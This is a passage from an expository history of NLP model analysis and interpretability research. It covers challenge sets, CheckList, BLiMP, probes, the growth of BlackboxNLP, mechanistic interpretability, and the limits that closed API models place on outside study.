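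In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro and colleagues turned such tests into a general procedure called CheckList. A tester lists the abilities a system should have, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- Simple cases with a known answer. A sentiment classifier should label "The food is not good" as negative.
- Changes that should make no difference. Replacing one city's name with another should leave the sentiment of a review the same.
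- Changes with a predictable direction. Adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the prediction more positive.

The last two kinds need no labelled data, because the tester compares the system's answers with each other. Templates with blanks generate many examples from each idea, much as Ratnaparkhi's templates generated features. In one of the paper's user studies, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier found new faults in it, even though they had already tested it extensively. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many faults. But the procedure can only find problems in abilities that somebody thought to list.

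### Whether older systems had the same faults

The translation comparisons tested both neural and older systems, and the older ones made more grammatical errors. Google's earlier, non-neural translator got 4 of 35 sentences right on a smaller version of Isabelle and colleagues' challenge set, and their own phrase-based system got 6.

The design of a phrase-based system helps explain these faults. Isabelle and colleagues' system was a log-linear model with more than 10,000 features, one of which was the output of a neural network. Its main models of fluent French scored each word using a span of five words, made up of that word and the four before it. In "Les appels répétés de sa mère auraient dû nous alerter", the span for "auraient" included "répétés de sa mère" but not the subject, "appels".

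There is less evidence about shortcuts, because the inference studies described above ran their challenge sets on neural networks, not on traditional systems with hand-written linguistic features. The closest substitute is the fastText result. That classifier predicted two thirds of SNLI's labels from half the input using only words and word pairs, so a log-linear model with the same information could probably do so too. A feature-based system that had word overlap as a feature would be just as likely to rely on it as a neural network.

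The difference is that in a system with hand-written features, the shortcut would be a named feature. A researcher could look up the weight of "the hypothesis contains *not*", see that it strongly favoured contradiction, and become suspicious of the dataset. The tagging and entity recognition papers suggest, however, that researchers did not usually publish such weights. Similar shortcuts in older datasets may well have gone unnoticed, but showing that would require running the new kinds of test on the old systems.

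### Results for Transformers

BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark, extends the agreement test to many parts of English grammar. One of its pairs contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it gives the first a higher probability. For their 2026 review, Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers on Transformers. In 7 of the 11 categories they report, the best Transformer matched or exceeded human accuracy, and all but 8 of 368 individual results were above the baseline.

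Median accuracy was above 85% in every category of agreement. These models learned by predicting words, so this result also contradicts the conclusion Linzen and colleagues drew in 2016. Medians were below 75% in six categories where grammar often depends on meaning, including quantifiers, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to, and words such as "any" that normally need a negative context.

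Ellipsis also involves meaning, yet several models matched or outperformed people on it. The review suggests that this is because BLiMP tests only a few types of ellipsis, and errors in these may be easy to detect. The medians combine large and small models, and larger models trained on more text generally did better, so the medians are a poor guide to the best current models, especially as the review covers papers only up to July 2025.

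Results in other languages are more mixed. The review also analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies of 113 languages, excluding established benchmarks. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher for each step up a scale of how much digital text and software a language has. Good results in English are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a language with few resources.

### What a passed test leaves open

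Passing several test items does not show that a system has learned the whole rule. In Isabelle and colleagues' study, Google's translator correctly translated sentences like "I brushed my teeth" in the first and third person, but failed in the second. A challenge set with only first-person examples would have missed this failure.

A system's preference between two given sentences may also differ from what it would produce. A translation system can give the correct version a higher probability than the incorrect one and still output a third sentence with a different mistake. Isabelle and colleagues therefore had people judge actual translations, although this made the test slower and harder to repeat.

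Minimal pairs also hide a problem with using probability as a measure of grammar. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and word choice, which can outweigh grammar when the sentences being compared are unrelated. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, point out that "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but probably more likely to occur than a long and unusual grammatical sentence about a rusty key. The two sentences in a minimal pair are about equally long and have nearly the same words, so the effects of length and word choice largely cancel out.

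The effect is large even when the score is an average per word, which reduces the influence of length. On a Dutch version of BLiMP, the language model Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 86% of pairs. But when Wang and colleagues compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from across the whole benchmark, the grammatical one scored higher only 63% of the time.

They then trained a linear probe to recognise English sentences that a program had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. When they applied the probe to the model's hidden representations of the Dutch sentences, the second figure rose from 63% to 73%, although the probe did slightly worse on the pairs (84%). The hidden representations therefore contain information about grammar that the sentence probabilities don't make clear. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses that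 information to predict the next word.

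## How analysis became a research area of its own, and why

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural language networks to 2016, the year of Linzen and colleagues' agreement test and the erasure experiments of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky. The date is approximate, since Li, Chen and colleagues had released their work on saliency in 2015, and Elman had searched his networks for grammatical categories in 1990. But such work had no regular venue within NLP, and many researchers doing it struggled to find an audience.

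### From a workshop to a conference track

In October 2018, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised a workshop called BlackboxNLP at EMNLP, one of the field's two leading conferences. The workshop received 75 submissions, and more than 600 conference attendees signed up for it (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*).

The subjects were already varied. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for using probes to correct a language model's verbs. Søgaard and colleagues found that removing punctuation from sentences hurt neural parsers more than it hurt the previous generation. Others worked with artificial languages. In an invited talk, Yoav Goldberg explained that the LSTM can count much better than the GRU, another popular recurrent design, because a GRU can only store values between −1 and 1. Recognising strings such as "aaabbb",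 which have equal numbers of each letter, requires counting. Ordinary benchmarks had shown little difference between the two designs.

ACL, the other leading conference, introduced a track, or subject category for submissions, on interpretability and analysis in 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers in this category at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the largest of any track that existed throughout the period.

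The conferences were also growing. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, collected 1,528 papers from the main proceedings of ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 2,121 in 2023, an increase of 39%. If analysis had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 90 papers to about 125, so the growth of the conferences accounts for about half of the 70 additional papers. The other half raised the area's share from about 5.9% to 7.5%. Some of that increase in share may come from how papers were labeled, because Mosbach and colleagues counted the whole EMNLP 2023 track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as analysis.

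The workshop has grown more slowly. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions, about a third more than in 2018, and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. Its host conference, EMNLP (2025), received over 8,000 submissions and accepted more than 3,000. But the workshop is a poor measure of the area's size, because authors can now send the same kind of paper to the main conference, and many researchers in the area prefer machine-learning conferences to NLP ones.

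### Whether opacity created the demand

Alishahi and colleagues wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand, and they presented their workshop as a response to this problem. Belinkov and Glass had made much the same argument, which the early probes fit well, since they looked for categories that older systems had received as input.

This is good evidence of what the founders of the area wanted to do, but weaker evidence that opacity caused the area to grow. That claim requires a comparison with the period before neural networks took over. They had already done so by 2018, when the citation data of Mosbach and colleagues begin, and the track and Zhu and Rzeszotarski's collection both begin in 2020.

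Anyone counting over a longer period would also have to decide what to include. Mosbach and colleagues define analysis as any research that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. McDonald and Nivre's 2007 comparison of two parsers would qualify, but at the time it counted as research on parsing. Some of the later growth may therefore be work that researchers had always done but now classified as analysis.

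Opacity alone does not seem to explain the demand for new analysis methods, and kernel methods are the best available test of this. Support vector machines with nonlinear kernels were also hard to interpret, yet no comparable literature on explaining them seems to have developed in NLP.

One likely reason is that researchers could avoid hard-to-read models with little loss of accuracy. Many support vector machines in NLP used a readable linear kernel, and in tagging a log-linear model was at least as accurate. By 2018, readable models usually gave worse results.

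Kernel methods also raised fewer questions about language. A person chose the features and the measure of similarity, and training only determined how much each training example mattered. If the input already included part-of-speech tags, there was no need to ask whether the system had discovered nouns. A network that received only words might have discovered them, and this possibility interested linguists and psychologists as well as engineers. Several papers at the first BlackboxNLP workshop borrowed their experiments from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. These explanations of why kernel methods did not lead to a similar research area are plausible, but they are conjectures.

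Kernel methods could also be explained. Croce and colleagues presented a system at the 2018 workshop that used a kernel to compare each new sentence's parse tree with a set of training examples, called landmarks, and passed the similarities to a neural network. To explain a decision, they traced it back through the network to the landmarks that had influenced it most, and showed these to the user as precedents. They tried this on semantic roles, among other tasks, and had people judge the explanations. The tracing technique came from research on neural networks and was applied here to an older kind of model.

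### Other causes

The concentration of research on one model, BERT, probably also contributed. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the papers added to the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, in 2021 cited BERT. The share was much lower for every other paper they examined, including the one that introduced the Transformer, which reached 27% in the same year, and the one on GloVe embeddings, which reached 21% in 2019. A paper can cite BERT without using it, but Zhu and Rzeszotarski also found that BERT and models derived from it accounted for 55% of all mentions of specific language models at EMNLP 2020.

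When research groups trained their own taggers, a study of one tagger's weights mainly interested the people who had built it. A study of BERT was relevant to everyone who used BERT, and anyone could download the model and check the results. This advantage cannot explain the first workshop, because BERT came out in the same month and the submissions dealt mostly with LSTMs and other earlier networks, but it may help explain the growth after 2018.

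Gururaja and colleagues also offer an explanation based on how research careers work. They interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and many described a recurring cycle. After an important new method appears, researchers apply it to one task after another, which is fairly easy and likely to succeed. When those gains run out, research on the method's flaws, including work on interpretability, bias and efficiency, becomes more prominent. Interviewees tended to see the earlier work as lower in status, and one called the later phase "the more interesting research".

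The cycle predicts analysis after any successful method, opaque or not, and the parser error studies of 2007 and 2012 fit. But those studies did not lead to a workshop and a conference track. The cycle also does not fit the timing for BERT, since Tenney and colleagues' probes and the HANS test for inference shortcuts both appeared in 2019, while researchers were still applying BERT to new tasks. The cycle may explain why individuals moved into analysis, but not why so many did so this time. The interviews are also limited evidence, since most of the participants worked in North America and all had published at least three papers, which leaves out newcomers and people who had left.

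Public calls for explanation are another possible cause. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. They describe the broader field of explainable AI as a response to demands from companies and researchers who had to justify automated decisions, especially in areas such as law and medicine. The increase covers all of machine learning, most of which never used linguistic features, so the changes in NLP cannot have caused it.

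These calls do not fit the early NLP research very well, because a probe that detects plural nouns is of little use to a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. The calls may have helped later by making interpretability a respectable subject with a wider audience. When Mosbach and colleagues asked NLP researchers why analysis was important, 66% chose explanations for users, but 90% chose understanding what models can and cannot do.

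Opacity is still a necessary part of the explanation, since researchers would have had little reason to build probes for a system whose features had names. But the kernel methods suggest that opacity alone was not enough. Demand seems to have grown when the opaque systems were also clearly the most accurate, had learned their own representations of language, and were available in a form that many people could study at once.

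### Whether analysis changed how systems are built

A common complaint about this research is that it describes models without helping anyone improve them. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers, consisting of everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024.

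Researchers in other areas also cite analysis papers. A randomly chosen analysis paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Comparing random pairs keeps a few famous papers from dominating the result. Within ACL and EMNLP, analysis papers received 2,283 citations, only 37% of them from other analysis papers. Interest varied by topic, with analysis papers making up 11.2% of references in the large language model track but 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

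Influential analysis papers were most often cited as background, and a citation alone does not show that a paper was useful. The researchers therefore examined 456 papers from outside the area, all of which the citation database Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited analysis papers. More than a third proposed new methods. For example, several new ways of choosing the worked examples in a prompt drew on an analysis of how such examples affect a model.

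This is a counterexample to the claim that analysis never leads to better systems, but it depends on a broad definition of analysis. Another of the examples is research on reducing bias, which often cites datasets for measuring stereotypes. Those datasets resemble challenge sets and do not require looking inside a network. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the usefulness of probes and interventions than the overall figure suggests.

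Analysis seems to have had less influence on the most successful research outside the area. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets, 28 were not highly influenced by any analysis paper. They often cited analysis work, but Mosbach and colleagues concluded that it had probably not driven their research.

The survey had similar results. Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered analysis important. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. Seventy-two percent thought analysis was very important for research on bias and 63% thought so for research on reasoning, while 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models.

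The figure of 133 is probably too high for the field as a whole. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks and public mailing lists, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. Of the respondents, 39% said they worked in the category that includes analysis, although analysis made up less than a tenth of the papers at ACL and EMNLP. The category was wider than the conference track, and people could choose several, but the gap is still large. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was a practitioner rather than a researcher.

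Selection bias does not explain everything, however, because respondents who worked on analysis or read a lot of it gave it less credit for progress than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may judge the area by its average papers, while outsiders know mainly the best ones.

When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified understanding instead of separate findings about particular models. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. One in ten said there was no agreement on which methods were reliable. Alishahi and colleagues had reported the same problem after the first workshop and called it a major challenge for the immediate future.

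Some of the difficulty is that an end-to-end network has no obvious place to put a correction, whereas Toutanova and colleagues could respond to their tagger's mistakes by writing a new feature. A researcher can add training examples that contradict a shortcut, as the HANS researchers did, but it is hard to predict how they will affect everything else the network has learned.

Several respondents rejected the question because they thought understanding language models was worthwhile whether or not it improved the models. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science."

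### A second community

Another group of researchers came to language models from computer vision. In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing a series of articles about image-recognition networks. They wanted to work out what individual units did and how connected units formed "circuits", small parts of the network that carry out a particular task. For example, one group of units detected curves, and later units combined their output to recognise more complex shapes. Olah called this work "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Saliency maps were then the dominant method for interpreting vision models, but researchers were increasingly sceptical of them.

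In 2021 members of the group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. One of their best-known discoveries was how attention heads work together to continue repeated text. Given "A B A B A", some heads, combined with others, locate an earlier "A" and what came after it, which leads the model to predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this went further than earlier NLP studies, which had described individual heads but not how pairs worked together.

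Many newcomers to this research came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they were often worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Charities that shared this concern gave millions of dollars in grants. This concern was another source of demand for analysis, unrelated to the loss of hand-written linguistic features.

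Until mid-2023 the group published mostly on blogs and online forums. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know the group existed. The reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability started with work from 2021 or 2022, and so left out most earlier NLP work.

When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers accused them of rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper on controlling models through their hidden representations ignored about five years of relevant research. The history of activation patching, which copies hidden values from one run of a model into another, supports the complaint. Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper in a popular guide, but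 Vig and colleagues had already used it in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the reply that detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms provide deeper insight than earlier methods did. They name no one who made this argument, and they accept that probing is much older than the mechanistic movement. The charge of rediscovery seems justified for several techniques, but not for the research as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since Wiegreffe had taken part in the earlier NLP dispute about attention. Much of their evidence for the quarrel is social media posts. But they credit the newcomers with much of the area's recent popularity.

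The word "mechanistic" has become less precise as more people have used it. Strictly, a mechanistic explanation identifies the causal steps inside a network that lead from an input to an output. Many researchers apply the word to any study of weights or hidden values, others to whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and others to all interpretability research. Some NLP researchers adopted it to show that they were taking part in that community's discussions, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that funding and student interest gave them good reason to.

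The two communities have since moved closer together. BlackboxNLP (2025) included a shared task, in which teams compete on the same problem. One track was for finding circuits, and another was for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Entries to the circuit track had to cover at least two models and two tasks, which made it harder to present a quirk of one model as a general finding. That year's *Accepted Papers* list for BlackboxNLP also includes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which had become popular mainly through Anthropic's work.

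### Models that outsiders cannot open

Unlike BERT, some later models are available only through an API, which accepts a text and returns the model's response. The company does not release the parameters or hidden representations. According to Zhu and Rzeszotarski, the GPT family had overtaken the BERT family at EMNLP 2023, with 30% of all mentions of specific models. GPT-3 and its successors accounted for 71% of the GPT mentions, so about a fifth of all mentions referred to closed models.

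Losing access affects some methods far more than others:

| Method | What the researcher needs | If the API returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Hidden representations | Impossible |
| Gradients | The parameters | Impossible |
| Attention weights | Values from inside the network | Impossible |
| Interventions on hidden values | The ability to change them during a run | Impossible |
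| Minimal pairs scored by probability | The probability of each sentence | Impossible, though the researcher can ask the model which sentence is correct |
| Erasing words from the input | The change in the output | Possible, but small changes in probability are invisible |
| Challenge sets of questions or translations | The answers | Possible |

Asking a model which of two sentences is correct is an imperfect substitute for comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, because the answer also depends on how well the model processes the question. The methods that remain usable are mainly those that check whether a system's answers are right or wrong. They can show that a system has a weakness but not where in the system it lies. Even these results can be hard to repeat, because a company may change or withdraw the model.

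Most of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed doubted that experiments on such models were scientifically valid, and one recalled similar criticism of research that relied on Google's search engine in the early 2000s. A researcher in industry disagreed and compared the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists share and hardly anyone could afford to build. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the comparison is weak in an important way because the collider is a public project and most large language models are not. The collider also gives physicists detailed measurements, while a researcher using an API receives only what the company decides to return.

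Companies can still apply every method to their own models. Anthropic, for example, analyzed Claude 3.5 Haiku. But outsiders without access to the model cannot repeat such a study or try a different method on the same hidden values. Wiegreffe and Pinter could make such checks when they disagreed with Jain and Wallace about attention.

Researchers can instead study open models and hope that the results carry over to closed ones. Pythia and Gemma are available to download, and older models are still used in research. In the quarter of EMNLP 2023 papers on language models that used terms such as "language model" least often, BERT and its relatives made up more than 40% of model mentions. Whether the results carry over depends partly on whether similar features and circuits occur in different models, an idea Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis. If it is true, a circuit found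 in a small open model could guide the study of a much larger one. If the larger model is closed, only the company that owns it, or someone the company gives access to, can check whether the circuit is there.
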